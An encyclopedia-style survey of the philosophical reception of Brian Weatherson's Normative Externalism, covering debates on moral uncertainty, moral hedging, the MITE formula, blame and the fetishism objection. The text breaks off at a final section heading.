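# How philosophers received Brian Weatherson's Normative Externalism

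## What the book argues

Brian Weatherson, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, published *Normative Externalism* with Oxford University Press on 27 March 2019. He argues that when people act or form beliefs by mistaken standards, we should judge them by the correct ones, however sincerely they hold their own. On his view, there is nothing good about living up to bad principles, and breaking them is not necessarily wrong.

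The book is part of a wider debate about moral uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which moral claims or theories are true, rather than about ordinary facts. A diner may know exactly how a steak was produced and still not know whether eating it is wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, theologians were arguing over such doubts in the seventeenth century. Jansenists held that one must avoid any act with even a small chance of being wrong, and Jesuits were more permissive. Philosophers returned to the question towards the end of the twentieth century and have discussed it steadily since Ted Lockhart's book *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* (2000). Several of them defend moral hedging, which means choosing an act because it limits how wrong one would be if a moral view one doubts turned out to be true. Weatherson thinks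 moral doubt gives no reason to hedge.

Weatherson described *Running Risks Morally* (2014) as part of a project defending normative externalism, and much of its argument reappears in the book. He was still finishing the manuscript when the American Philosophical Association interviewed him (APA 2018). Asked for a favourite quotation, he gave Polonius's advice in *Hamlet*, "To thine own self be true", because, he said, nothing else so succinctly sums up "a set of false philosophical views". The line became the title of the book's opening section. The first half of the book is about ethics and the second is about epistemology, the theory of knowledge and rational belief.

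### The thesis and its rivals

Normative externalism is the view that the most important standards for judging acts, beliefs and people do not depend on what those people think the standards are, or on what they should think they are. This is a bold thesis because it applies even to someone with good evidence for a false moral view, perhaps one taught by every parent and teacher they trusted. Weatherson holds that the true standard still applies to that person. He says people should follow good principles "because they are good, not because they are one's own", a line Claire Field quotes at the start of a 2020 review, *Normative Externalism by Brian Weatherson*.

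Normative internalism is the opposing family of views, on which what someone ought to do or believe depends on their own principles, evidence or other mental states. On one version, which Bruce Russell (2020) calls radical subjectivism in a review also titled *Normative Externalism*, what matters most is following the principles you actually hold. On another, rational internalism, what matters most is following the principles it is rational for you to accept.

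Russell points out that Weatherson states his thesis at more than one strength. At the start of the book, it is a claim about the most important standards. A few pages later, Weatherson denies that thinking one's belief irrational makes the belief worse "in any way". Near the end of the ethics half, he gives the core idea as the claim that moral norms are independent both of what one thinks they are and of what one should think they are. The differences matter for the critics because someone who sees a little value in following one's conscience can accept the claim about the most important standards, but not the claim that conscience counts for nothing.

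The book's thesis is separate from other philosophical views called "externalism". A normative externalist can agree that a person's evidence consists entirely of their own experiences and beliefs, which many epistemologists would call an internalist position. Weatherson also takes no side in the older dispute between "internalists" and "externalists" over whether moral judgements motivate people by themselves.

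### Robespierre, Antoine and the dilemma

Weatherson's main example against radical subjectivism is the French revolutionary Maximilien Robespierre, the architect of the Reign of Terror. Robespierre followed his principles and executed people on what Weatherson calls "incredibly flimsy pretexts". If living up to one's own principles were what mattered most, we should judge him fairly favorably. Weatherson considers him a fanatic and a monster, and thinks we should wish he had been more of a hypocrite.

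The example does not count against rational internalism, though. Weatherson says that Robespierre had ample reason to see that he was mistaken. So Robespierre did not follow the principles it was rational for him to accept, and a rational internalist can condemn the Terror as readily as anyone.

To address that view, Weatherson invents Antoine, whose terrible principles are more coherent. A prankster threatens to play a prank on 101 people unless Antoine plays one on a particular member of the group. Antoine concludes that somebody should kill the prankster, and he believes that his evidence supports this conclusion. In setting out the argument, Russell supposes that the conclusion also fits with Antoine's other beliefs and intuitions. Is it rational for Antoine to accept it?

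A rational internalist might take rationality to depend on how well Antoine's beliefs fit together, or on what he thinks his evidence supports. Antoine then counts as rational, and rational internalism excuses a killing over a prank, just as radical subjectivism would. Alternatively, the rational internalist might say that rationality depends on what the evidence really supports, whatever Antoine thinks it supports. That condemns Antoine, but it judges him by a standard he does not share, as externalism does. So rational internalism either excuses fanatics or becomes externalism. This dilemma holds only if there is no other reasonable way to understand "rational", and critics tried to find one.

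### The symmetry argument

Weatherson thinks the best case for internalism starts from ordinary caution about facts. In the standard example, from the philosopher Frank Jackson, Jill is a doctor whose patient has a minor skin complaint. One of drugs A and B will cure him completely and the other will kill him, but she cannot tell which is which. Drug C will relieve the complaint without quite curing it. Suppose a full cure scores 10, death −100 and partial relief 9. Drug A is equally likely to cure or kill, so its expected score is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−100) = −45, and drug B's is the same. Drug C scores 9 for certain. Jill should obviously prescribe C, even though she knows that one of the other two drugs is better.

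The case shows why philosophers distinguish an objective from a subjective "ought". The objective "ought" depends on the facts, so Jill objectively ought to prescribe whichever of A and B is the cure. The subjective "ought" depends on her beliefs about the facts, so she subjectively ought to prescribe C. (Some philosophers use her evidence instead of her beliefs.) Weatherson agrees that the doctor morally ought to choose the safe drug, as Field notes in *Recklessness and Uncertainty*.

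Internalists use the symmetry argument to extend the point to morality. Doubt about facts can make a safe second-best option the right choice. They argue that a theory should treat moral doubt in much the same way, so moral doubt can also make the safe option right. An externalist lets Jill's uncertainty about the drugs affect what she should do, but gives no such role to anyone's uncertainty about morality. Internalists say this difference is unjustified.

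Weatherson answers with a moral case that has the same structure. A woman's friend, fairly late in a pregnancy, wants her help getting an abortion. The woman does not know whether such an abortion is morally like killing a three-year-old child. She can help her friend, turn her in to the authorities, or do nothing. If the abortion is like murder, helping makes her an accomplice. If it is not, turning her friend in is an attack on the friend's autonomy and a gross betrayal. Doing nothing avoids both serious wrongs, so it corresponds to drug C, and the symmetry argument implies that she should do nothing.

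Weatherson says it is not. If abortion is permissible, she should help her friend, and if it is like murder, she should turn her friend in. A third course does not become right just because she is unsure which is true.

One of his reasons is that people feel differently about factual and moral mistakes once they discover them. Weatherson compares two people, Hannah and Hannibal. Hannah takes her spouse to a good restaurant, but it has bad supplies that day and her spouse falls ill. Hannibal, a father in the 1950s, saves for his son's college education but not his daughter's, and she cannot afford to go. When they learn the truth, Hannah should feel sorry for her spouse but has no reason to reproach herself, while Hannibal should feel guilty and ashamed. Both made things worse and both acted well by their own lights, so neither the objective nor the subjective "ought" separates them. Weatherson's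 own standard does, because it applies the correct moral principles to the facts as the person believes them to be, and only Hannah meets it.

Another reason comes from cases about prudence rather than morality. Suppose that welfare in fact consists of health, happiness and friendship. Ricky is baking a cake for himself and reaches for an unmarked bottle of syrup, which he is fairly sure is sweetener but might be arsenic. Using it would be irrational, because he would be risking his health, which is part of his welfare. Bob has a colleague who thinks that welfare consists only of love and the appreciation of beauty. Bob doubts this but is not certain that it is false. He doesn't enjoy visual art, and one evening he walks home instead of stopping at a gallery. Weatherson thinks this choice is perfectly rational, because Bob risks only something that might have been part of his welfare had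 his colleague been right. It is irrational to gamble with the things that make up your welfare, but it does not follow that you must protect everything that might, for all you know, be one of them.

Weatherson thinks moral doubt works like Bob's doubt, not Ricky's. The comparison will persuade readers who agree with him about Bob, but a defender of hedging can reply that Bob had some small reason to go into the gallery. Weatherson admits that his view is not intuitive. He supports it by arguing that hedging requires moral fetishism, an unattractive concern with rightness as such, and that internalist rules lead to a regress.

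The 2014 paper also contains a more formal argument, about a diner called Martha. She prefers steak to tofu, has studied the arguments about eating meat, and is nearly sure, correctly, that it is permissible. The simplest principle that would still require her to order the tofu is that it is wrong to choose an option that might be wrong when a definitely permissible one is available. But suppose Martha is certain of that principle, certain that tofu is permissible, and aware of her own state of mind. Then she can deduce that steak is wrong for her now, so she cannot coherently remain nearly sure that it is permissible. The principle therefore rules out ordinary moral doubt for anyone who believes it. This is a good argument against one crude rule, but Weatherson concedes that most advocates of hedging hold something subtler, such as Lockhart's view that taking the moral risk is irrational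 but not itself wrong.

Weatherson raises a further difficulty, even for readers who find the two kinds of doubt alike. If ignorance of morality deserves the same treatment as ignorance of fact, then so should ignorance of what one's own principles require. But a man with bad principles might also misapply them. He would then violate both the correct principles and his own, while believing that he was complying with the principles he thinks he has. Full symmetry would require us to find something good to say about him, and Weatherson finds nothing plausible. So symmetry has to stop somewhere, and once it does, the general idea that all ignorance is alike no longer supports treating moral and factual ignorance alike.

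In Weatherson's view, Martha may order the steak because eating meat is in fact permissible in her story, regardless of how confident she is that it is. He does not advise people to act on whichever moral view they find most probable. He also allows plenty of caution about facts, and he treats whether cows have souls as a factual question. Someone who believes that killing is wrong because it destroys a soul, and who thinks a cow may well have one, therefore acts immorally in eating beef. The risk of showing a particular vice, such as cowardice, can also be a reason against an act, though often a weak one.

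### The epistemological half

The dilemma about Antoine depended on what a person's evidence really supports, which is the subject of the book's second half. Its main thesis, Change Evidentialism, is that only new evidence bearing on a claim can oblige a rational person to change their attitude to it. That attitude may be belief, disbelief or a credence (a degree of belief from 0 to 1). The thesis applies only to attitudes that were rational to begin with, so someone who misjudged the evidence at the outset should reconsider even without new evidence.

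Suppose a friend you trust tells you that the Detroit Tigers won last night. If you then read in the newspaper that they lost, you have new evidence about the game and should change your mind. The same goes if you find out that your friend was lying. Higher-order evidence is evidence about how well you have handled your evidence, such as learning that you have taken a drug that impairs reasoning. The drug has no bearing on whether the Tigers won, so according to Change Evidentialism, learning about it does not oblige you to give up your belief if that belief was a rational response to what your friend told you. Reviewers found this conclusion hard to accept.

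Under the opposing principles, whether a belief is rational depends on whether it is rational to think it rational. Weatherson calls these level-crossing principles, and objects that in some cases they would require people to become more confident when they plainly should not. Rejecting them means accepting that some odd states of mind are rational. Aki, another of his characters, has convinced herself by bad arguments that nobody should ever believe anything on another person's word. When a friend tells her that the Tigers won, she believes it anyway, while also believing that it is irrational for her to do so. Weatherson calls her "a paragon of rationality" and likens her to Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery while convinced that he is doing wrong.

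## Two allies, Harman and Hedden, and the replies to them

Elizabeth Harman (2015) and Brian Hedden (2016) argued against moral hedging before Weatherson's book appeared, and their arguments support the ethical half of the book. Harman argues that if moral doubt affected what people should do, then moral conviction would excuse people who do terrible things. Hedden argues that the leading theory of how to hedge does not work, and then asks whether anyone needs such a theory.

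### Harman's argument from blame

Harman (2015), in *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty*, rejects uncertaintism, the view that a person's degrees of belief in moral claims bear on how that person should act. The paper begins with a case that seems to support uncertaintism. B is 90% sure that a certain act is morally required, though failing to do it would be only a minor wrong, and gives the remaining 10% to the view that the act is deeply wrong. It seems that B should hold back, just as a homeowner buys fire insurance without expecting a fire. If B goes ahead and the act turns out to be deeply wrong, "I believed it was required" will not satisfy the victim.

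The "should" here is subjective, because it depends on B's state of mind. If a 90–10 split can settle what B should do, so can complete certainty. Uncertaintism therefore implies that someone who is certain of a false moral view should do whatever that view requires. Harman adds that people are blameworthy for an act only if they subjectively should not have done it. For example, if Anne gives her dying husband poison that she has every reason to think is the cure, she does what she subjectively should do, so she is not to blame for poisoning him.

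Harman argues that if uncertaintism is true, being convinced of a false moral view excuses people. She holds that it does not excuse them, and concludes that uncertaintism is false.

The controversial claim is that false moral views do not excuse. Harman thinks cases like Anne's give no support to the opposite view, though some philosophers seem to infer it from them. Anne is blameless because she does not know that she is poisoning anyone. We can explain this by saying that people are blameworthy only if they believe their act has the features that make it wrong, without adding that they must also believe that those features make it wrong.

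Harman therefore considers people with false moral views. Max kills innocent people to protect the finances of his Mafia family, sincerely convinced that loyalty demands it. Gail avenges a member of her gang by killing a rival who had nothing to do with the death. Both know that they are killing innocent people, and Harman thinks that is enough to make them blameworthy. An opponent might say that they must have been careless in forming their moral views, and that we should blame them only for that. Harman replies that ethics is hard, and that Max and Gail could think about morality as much as most people do, listen to the arguments, and still conclude that everyone else has fallen for a "wimpy" morality. In her view, they are blameworthy because they care too little about what matters, and their false beliefs are part of the same failing.

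Harman proposes Actualism in place of uncertaintism. According to Actualism, how people subjectively should act usually depends on their beliefs about the facts and on whichever moral theory is true. This is close to Weatherson's standard. Moral beliefs matter only when they give someone grounds for a belief about the facts.

Harman tests the proposal on a father who has taught his son to drive and has promised to teach the boy's twin sister, Sue. After hearing some conservative speeches, the father is 10% confident that teaching a woman to drive is a grave wrong. If the wrong would be grave enough, uncertaintism implies that he should break his promise. Harman says that he should teach her, and that Sue could reasonably resent a refusal even if she knew he was only avoiding a moral risk.

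Bernard, a slaveholder in the early 1800s, is 90% sure that he must beat slaves who disobey him and 10% sure that beating them is deeply wrong. Uncertaintism and Harman's Actualism both imply that he should stop. Uncertaintists point to the risk he is taking, while Harman points to what he knows he is doing, which is beating captive people. She thinks that cases like Bernard's draw people to uncertaintism. If Actualism handles these cases equally well, they give no reason to prefer uncertaintism. The two views disagree only about cases like Bob's, and Harman admits that her verdict on Bob will appeal mainly to readers who already doubt that false moral views excuse those who act on them.

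### Replies to the argument from blame

Andrew Sepielli, who defends hedging, denies that his kind of uncertaintism excuses Max or Bob. In *How Moral Uncertaintism Can Be Both True and Interesting* (2017), he replaces credences with what he calls epistemic probabilities, which are the probabilities people mention when they express their credences. Someone who says "there's a 20% chance of rain" is talking about the weather, not their own mind, and may be wrong. Bob's credence in the conservative view is 10%, but Sepielli puts its epistemic probability at about zero, because he thinks morality concerns things like pleasure, pain and autonomy, not the "proper roles" of women. His theory therefore does not imply that Bob should break his promise.

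This answers the example, but Sepielli arrives at zero by expressing his own credences, and Bob would say 10% if he expressed his. Sepielli therefore avoids excusing Bob by judging him against a standard that Bob does not share, which is one side of the dilemma Weatherson posed about Antoine.

Jay Geyer's *Moral Uncertainty and Moral Culpability* (2018) replies more simply that advice about moral uncertainty concerns what it is rational to do, not what is morally right. Max may act rationally, given his convictions, and still deserve moral blame. Geyer concludes that Harman's argument works only against a small group of internalist views that nobody holds. His reply separates uncertaintism from claims about excuses, but it also gives up the claim that hedging is morally required. A defender of the rational reading must still answer Weatherson's examples about prudence, which suggest that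 ignoring this kind of doubt can be perfectly rational.

Geyer also questions whether false moral views never excuse. He suspects that we condemn Max and Gail because we assume their beliefs are unjustified. When he imagines them growing up where every trusted authority approved of revenge killings, he is much less inclined to blame them. He also describes Glinda, who has a justified but mistaken view about abortion, and expects most of us not to blame her for acting on it. Harman had anticipated part of this reply. She allows, for the sake of argument, that Max could have a justified belief based on what others told him, and she still considers him clearly blameworthy. In a Heidelberg dissertation on the psychology of moral uncertainty, Theisen found that lay people did not treat moral ignorance as an excuse. This suggests that Harman's judgement is common, though it does not show that it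 is correct.

Uncertaintists could also say that their "ought" depends only on a person's moral beliefs, and isn't meant to settle what the person should do all things considered. Harman thinks this would make their claims true but uninteresting. For example, Nora might know that scientists agree that the earth is more than 6,000 years old, and also that Tom says it isn't. There is a sense in which Nora should believe Tom if we ignore everything except what he says, but that isn't worth knowing.

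Sepielli agrees about Nora but thinks moral uncertainty is different. Someone who wants to do what there is most reason to do, but doesn't know what that is, can only give it their best try. He thinks they can use a norm based on the probabilities of moral views to work out what their best try would be. They cannot use actualism for this, because it requires them to follow the true theory and they don't know which one that is.

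Sepielli still accepts part of Harman's view. Harman describes Mary, who mistakes a bad way of reasoning for a good one, and says that her mistake does not make it a good way for her to reason. Sepielli agrees that Mary's conclusion is irrational given her evidence. He adds that it is rational relative to her beliefs about what her evidence supports, and that no overall verdict combines the two assessments. He makes the same division for action. A person who is certain of a moral theory follows it, and a person who is uncertain can be guided only by the probabilities, so he thinks nobody experiences the two assessments as a conflict.

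But people can also be unsure how to hedge, unsure what to do about that, and so on without end. Sepielli thinks that the answer often stops changing at some point. Suppose someone finds a theory that favors act A slightly more probable than one that favors act B, but more is at stake according to the second. She is also much more confident in hedging than in following the likelier theory. Hedging favors B. If she asks how to handle her remaining doubt about hedging, following the likelier rule and hedging between the rules both favor B again. She can settle on B without ever becoming certain of a theory. Sepielli admits that this is harder with many acts and theories. It also depends on comparing how much is at stake according to rival views, and Hedden denies that there is a principled way to do that.

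### Hedden's case against MITE

Hedden, in *Does MITE Make Right?*, adds a third "ought" to the objective and subjective ones. The super-subjective ought takes account of moral doubt as well as factual doubt. Its leading theory is MITE, short for "Maximize InterTheoretic Expectation", and Hedden attributes versions of it to Ted Lockhart, Jacob Ross and Sepielli. It ranks each act A by this sum:

IE(A) = Σᵢ P(Tᵢ) × Σⱼ P(Oⱼ | A) × Vᵢ(Oⱼ)

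Here P(Tᵢ) is the person's credence in moral theory Tᵢ, P(Oⱼ | A) is the probability of outcome Oⱼ if they do A, and Vᵢ(Oⱼ) is the value of that outcome according to Tᵢ. We work out the act's expected value on each theory, multiply it by the person's credence in that theory, and add up the results. MITE is appealing because it counts both probability and stakes. Suppose someone is 51% confident that having an abortion would be slightly better than not having one, and 49% confident that it would be monstrous. A rule of following the more likely theory would ignore how much more is at stake on the other one.

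But to add the values up, we need to measure them in the same units. Hedden considers someone who is sure that only happiness matters, but unsure whether to count total or average happiness. A policy would raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion and cut average happiness from x to x/2. Total happiness would rise from 6 billion × x to 12 billion × x, a gain of 6 billion × x, while average happiness would fall by only x/2. The gain is 12 billion times as large as the loss, so MITE favors the policy unless the person is over 99.9999999916% confident that average happiness is what counts, a result Hedden calls crazy.

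A moral theory generally gives only an ordering of outcomes and gambles, and many different sets of numbers fit the same ordering. We could multiply the average view's numbers by something very large, but any multiplier fixes a population size at which total happiness starts to outweigh average happiness, and neither theory determines what that size should be.

Lockhart's solution is to treat every theory as having the same amount at stake in every choice. Hedden objects that this rules out, without argument, the possibility that a decision matters more on one theory than on another. Sepielli once proposed looking for cases on which the theories agree, but has since given up the proposal. Suppose there are three worlds, each with one inhabitant, whose happiness is 10, 4 or 2. The average and total views of happiness agree about how these worlds compare, so we could give them the values 10,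 4 and 2 on both views. But the views also agree about how the worlds compare if each has two inhabitants at those same levels of happiness, and then the average view gives them 10, 4 and 2, while the total view gives them 20, 8 and 4. If we make the numbers match for the larger worlds instead, they stop matching for the smaller ones.

Ross suggests working backwards from what it would be rational to do when someone is divided between two theories. Hedden replies that MITE was supposed to tell us that. It could still help people make their judgements about hedging consistent, but he has few such judgements to start from and suspects that most readers do too.

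Some theories do not fit MITE. Many people believe in supererogation, the idea that some good acts go beyond what duty requires. Suppose a theory requires people to give $1,000 to charity and says that giving more is better but optional. If we assign a higher value to giving more, MITE requires even someone who is certain of this theory to give as much as possible. If we assign both choices the same value, the slightest credence in a theory that mildly favors keeping the money makes MITE forbid giving more than $1,000.

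Choosing the numbers more carefully doesn't solve this either. Suppose it is permissible either to save $1,000 or to donate it, but donating online is better than donating by slow post. If "permissible either way" means equal in value, saving must equal both ways of donating, so the two ways of donating must equal each other, even though one is better. Hedden finds a similar problem with theories that forbid taking any risk of committing murder, however small, for a chance of saving a life. He accepts that each theory might fit some formal framework, but hedging requires one framework that fits them all.

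These objections do not show that every rule for moral uncertainty fails. The rule of following the most probable theory needs no common scale, and Hedden objects only briefly that it ignores the stakes. Harman would say that the puzzle about comparing theories loses its importance once we reject uncertaintism. Hedden thinks the puzzle's difficulty gives us reason to ask whether we need a super-subjective ought at all.

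### Whether moral doubt needs its own "ought"

Hedden identifies three reasons for having a subjective ought as well as an objective one. Suppose you give a friend with a headache some pills that turn out to be rat poison. You could not have known what they were, the instruction "give only painkillers" would not have helped you choose, and you are not to blame. The subjective ought is meant to depend on what you can access, guide your choices, and fit our judgements about blame.

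Hedden doubts that any of these reasons extends to moral uncertainty. He finds it plausible that basic moral truths are a priori, or knowable by reflection alone. If so, anyone could in principle discover them by reflection, which is not true of what is in a bottle. As for guidance, people who are unsure about morality often have ordinary reasons to keep thinking. A super-subjective "ought" would add only advice about hedging, and Hedden considers the wish for such advice fetishistic. On blame, he cites Harman's earlier work but admits that her view is less compelling when the stakes are lower or the moral mistake is less glaring. He also argues that an excuse does not require a special "ought". A brutal childhood may partly excuse a violent man even though there is no sense in which he ought to have been violent.

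This last point makes Hedden's position less dependent than Harman's on what we think of Max and Gail. Even if Geyer is right that justified moral mistakes excuse people, Hedden can still deny that those people did what they ought to have done. His point about access is weaker, because a truth that years of reflection might reveal is little help to someone who has to decide this afternoon, and Sepielli's "best try" is meant for that person. Hedden says that his case is not "water-tight".

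Jennifer Rose Carr's *Normative Uncertainty without Theories* (2020) responds to the problem of common units. Carr keeps the idea of maximizing expected value but divides a person's credence among normative hypotheses that are not whole theories, so there should be no need to compare theories. Ron Aboodi disagrees in *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparisons* (2022). He argues that the difficulty is justifying comparisons of value, and that it arises whether or not the things compared are theories. But he also argues that Carr's method can still be put into practice. If he is right, Hedden's objection limits hedging but does not make it impossible.

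In *The Value of Normative Information* (2021), Jeffrey Sanford Russell (not the reviewer Bruce Russell) challenges Hedden's claim that ordinary reasons explain why we should keep thinking about morality. His example concerns rational choice, but he means the lesson to cover moral questions too. Rita can keep a sticker worth 32 to her, or give it up for a coin toss that yields a mug worth 96 on heads and nothing on tails. She thinks two decision theories are equally likely to be correct. Standard expected utility theory values the gamble at 48, and a risk-averse theory values it at 24. An oracle offers to tell her which theory is correct before she chooses.

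Surely she should ask. She will then gamble if the standard theory is correct and keep the sticker if it isn't. But both theories rank this plan below simply gambling. The standard theory values the plan at 40 and gambling at 48, while the risk-averse theory values them at 22 and 24.

Russell concludes that if learning the truth is worthwhile here, Rita needs a different theory, one that takes normative uncertainty into account. He suggests asking how good each option is according to each theory, assuming that theory is correct, and then averaging the results. Asking the oracle now scores (48 + 32) ÷ 2 = 40. Gambling scores (48 + 24) ÷ 2 = 36, and keeping the sticker scores 32.

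An externalist can resist this argument. Suppose that the standard theory is correct, and that Rita should simply do what the correct theory recommends on the assumption that it is correct. Then asking first and gambling straight away are equally good, because both lead her to gamble. So externalists can say that it is fine to ask. But they cannot say that asking is better, and many people will think that it is. Russell also finds a problem with his own starting point. If risk aversion might be rational, then always valuing information about norms conflicts with always valuing information about ordinary facts. So we cannot accept the principle behind his argument for hedging without giving up another attractive one.

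### When beliefs about facts depend on beliefs about morality

Harman and Hedden assume that we can separate a person's uncertainty about the facts from their uncertainty about morality. Abelard Podgorski, in *Normative Uncertainty and the Dependence Problem* (2020), describes cases in which we can't. In one, he knows that his friend Ulrikke volunteers every Saturday for whatever cause she considers worthiest, and he trusts her judgement. If he became convinced that relieving poverty was the worthiest cause, he would expect to find her at the homeless shelter, so his belief about where she is depends on his beliefs about morality.

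In the case he uses against existing theories, an honest angel who knows what is good brings Heloise a box and tells her that something very good will happen if she opens it. Heloise should obviously open it. She then hears a squeal and realizes that the box contains one of two rare creatures, an azzip or a buzzip. She gives equal credence to two theories of value. On Theory A, which is true, releasing an azzip is worth +1 and releasing a buzzip is worth −2. Theory B reverses these numbers. In a second version, a devil who is just as honest and well informed brings the box and promises something very bad.

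Heloise trusts the angel, so she thinks the angel's box contains an azzip if Theory A is true and a buzzip if Theory B is true, which makes her 50% confident of each creature. If we combine these credences with the true theory, as Actualism seems to require, opening the box has an expected value of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−2) = −0.5, so she should leave it closed. The devil's box gets the same score, even though the angel's is certain to be good and the devil's is certain to be bad. MITE does no better, because opening either box scores −0.5 on both theories and therefore on average.

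Defenders of hedging can easily repair Hedden's formula by replacing the probability of an outcome given the act with its probability given both the act and the theory in question. The angel's box contains an azzip if Theory A is true and a buzzip if Theory B is true, so opening it scores +1 either way. Opening the devil's box scores −2. Russell's proposal about Rita is essentially the same repair. The repair does not answer Hedden's objection about common units, which Podgorski leaves aside.

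Externalists have no equally easy repair. They could calculate Heloise's probabilities on the assumption that Theory A is true, which gives the right answer about both boxes, but the same method fails in another case. Russell imagines offering Rita a bet that pays 10 if the risk-averse theory is correct and costs her 2 if the standard theory is. Given her credences, the bet has an expected value of +4. Yet if the standard theory is correct, the method implies that she should refuse, as though she already knew which theory was correct.

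The alternative is to accept that Heloise should leave the angel's present closed. Harman accepts a similar result in a footnote about Arthur. An oracle tells Arthur that he is morally required to push a button, and because he has bad moral views, he concludes that pushing it will do something that is in fact wrong. Actualism implies that he should not push it. Harman tries to make this easier to accept by suggesting that Arthur is already blameworthy for his moral beliefs. That suggestion is harder to apply to Heloise, who is only undecided between two theories and has an angel's word that opening the present will do good.

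## Replies from defenders of moral hedging, 2014 to 2022

The charge of moral fetishism is central to Weatherson's case against hedging, though Hedden makes it only briefly. Defenders of hedging have answered it at length. They have also had to deal with a regress, because people unsure about morality are usually also unsure about the rules for handling moral doubt.

### The fetishism argument

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith distinguishes two ways of wanting to do what is right. Some people value the things that make acts right, such as honesty, fairness and the welfare of their friends, as ends in themselves. Philosophers call this wanting the right *de re*. Others want to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be, which is wanting it *de dicto*. Smith thinks someone with only the *de dicto* motive has made a fetish of morality. As Weatherson puts it, a good person who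 sees a child drowning dives in because the child needs rescuing, not because rescuing children is right.

He applies this to Martha, the diner who is nearly sure that eating steak is permissible. She does not value the cow's interests above her dinner, and she does not have to, because eating meat is permissible in the example. He concludes that only a concern for morality as such could lead her to order the tofu.

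Weatherson supports this with another case about prudence. Bruce is nearly certain that welfare consists of health, happiness and friendship, but suspects that "higher" pleasures such as art might count for more. He would enjoy an evening at a gallery, though not as much as playing video games with his friends. If he chose the gallery, he would be pursuing welfare as such, rather than any of the things that make up his welfare. Weatherson finds this perverse, in the same way that it would be perverse to take a pill that gave you preferences sure to be satisfied, such as a preference for the USA to have more people than Monaco. More of your preferences would be satisfied, but you would have none of the things you wanted before.

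The argument still leaves room for caution. The philosopher Dan Moller imagines Frank, the dean of a medical school, whose ten-member ethics committee agrees that research plan B is permissible. Four members think plan A would be a moral catastrophe, but Frank chooses it because it involves slightly less paperwork. Weatherson agrees that this looks bad, but points out that the four may know something about the plan's effects that Frank does not. He then supposes that everyone knows all the effects, and that A passes every moral test except Kant's categorical imperative. The four are Kantians who think they can answer the latest objections to Kant. In that case, he says, their opinion should not matter to Frank "one whit". This version separates moral doubt from factual doubt well, but real committees seldom disagree only about moral theory.

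Hedden makes a narrower charge, objecting only to the motive for hedging, which is a wish to minimize how wrong one can expect to be. He accepts that people who want to think further about a moral question need not be fetishists, especially if they are wondering about something specific like fairness or respect. He also wants people's motives to respond to their moral beliefs. His position avoids treating moral reflection as a vice, but he then needs to explain why a concern with rightness is healthy while someone is thinking and unhealthy once they have to act.

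### What a hedger has to care about

In *Moral Uncertainty and Fetishistic Motivation*, Sepielli (2016) denies that hedgers need the *de dicto* motive. Someone with a credence of 0.5 that animal suffering matters can be moved, to some extent, by the suffering itself. People often act on uncertain beliefs, for example by driving to a shop that may be closed. In many cases nobody doubts that the considerations matter. The members of a medical review board may care about both patients' autonomy and their well-being, and be unsure only how to weigh one against the other.

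If someone asked Martha why she refused the steak, she would probably mention the chance of doing something very wrong, which sounds like a concern with wrongness. Sepielli argues that if she mentioned only the cow's suffering, people would assume she was sure it was a reason not to eat meat. She mentions her doubt to avoid misleading them, so her answer does not show what moves her. He adds that Smith's later work supports him, because Smith holds that a moral judgement's power to motivate depends on both its importance and the person's confidence in it, and does not consider less confident judgements more fetishistic.

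Weatherson had conceded that the risk of a specific wrong, such as cowardice, can be a weak reason against an act. Sepielli replies that murder is a specific wrong too. Martha might refuse the steak because she fears that killing a cow is tantamount to murder, and the risk of murder is much harder to outweigh than the risk of cowardice. The reply is effective because it relies on Weatherson's own concession. To resist it, he would have to explain why wanting not to murder is more fetishistic than wanting not to be a coward.

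In *Rationality and Moral Risk*, a dissertation defending hedging, Christian Tarsney (2017) argues that Smith's original argument raises a problem for Weatherson. Smith assumed that a good person's motives change with their moral judgements. For example, a utilitarian who reads Kant and becomes a Kantian should start to care about keeping promises even when breaking them would make people happier. But on Weatherson's view, good people care about whatever in fact matters, so if utilitarianism is true, the convert would be a better person if their motives stayed the same. This counts against Weatherson's view, though he may be willing to accept it, given his admiration for Huckleberry Finn.

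Tarsney prefers Jamie Dreier's suggestion that good people want to be the sort of people who care about the right things for their own sake. Someone who comes to think that animal suffering might matter will then try to develop some concern for animals. Once they have that concern, they no longer need the thought that it is morally required. This is a plausible account of how people change their diets. It is less helpful when someone has to make a single decision before they have time to develop a new concern.

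### Whether the motive is bad, and whether that matters

Even if hedgers care about rightness as such, the motive may be harmless. Sepielli points out that Smith was criticizing people whose only basic motive is a concern for rightness. A person could act directly on their concern for others when they know what matters, and fall back on a concern for rightness when they don't. Tarsney gives the example of someone who returns an overgenerous tax refund "because it was the right thing to do", which seems admirable. Weatherson admits such cases are awkward for him. He has to say that people who act from conscience are really responding to something like fairness, even if they describe their motive differently and cannot say what it is.

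Sepielli also argues that an uncertain person who does not use a rule for handling her doubt has to take what he calls a "leap of faith", which is reckless by her own standards. He sees no reason to think her motives would then be any better.

Sepielli's most important reply is that bad motives would not show that hedging is mistaken. Weatherson argues by analogy and never states a general link between motives and norms. Sepielli thinks the analogy needs one, because otherwise we could not infer anything about what Martha or Bruce should do from a resemblance between their motives. He rejects the link. Someone who saves a child for the publicity deserves less credit but still does the right thing. A person's motives might still be evidence against a norm, but something else would have to make the norm false, and we would have to weigh that evidence against the arguments for hedging.

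Given this reply, Weatherson can still use the fetishism argument to weaken the comparison between moral and factual risk, and so reduce our motivation to look for a hedging rule. But the argument does not refute such a rule if there are independent reasons to accept one.

Motives matter more on some other accounts of hedging. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord call one option more "appropriate" than another if a rational and morally conscientious person with the same beliefs and options would prefer it. On this definition, whether hedging is appropriate depends on what conscientious people care about. An externalist could object that such people care about what actually matters, not about the theories they find plausible.

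MacAskill and colleagues think there is intuitively something wrong with choosing an option that every moral theory you take seriously forbids when those theories all permit another option. They think this holds even if the true theory favors your choice. Weatherson can partly agree. He says that someone who eats meat while nearly sure it is wrong is a hypocrite, and that giving up on morality for a tastier lunch shows bad character. Huckleberry Finn also acts against his moral beliefs, but he does it for Jim's freedom.

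Weatherson denies that Martha is a hypocrite, because a small doubt about what is valuable need not change what a person values. He adapts an example from the philosopher Lara Buchak, in which Annie receives evidence that makes her slightly more confident that her brother Jack did something horrible. She is still almost sure that he is innocent, and she can reasonably value their relationship as much as before. The example explains why small doubts need not change our feelings, but it is less clear that it justifies ignoring those doubts when a great deal is at stake.

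### Prudence and moral inquiry

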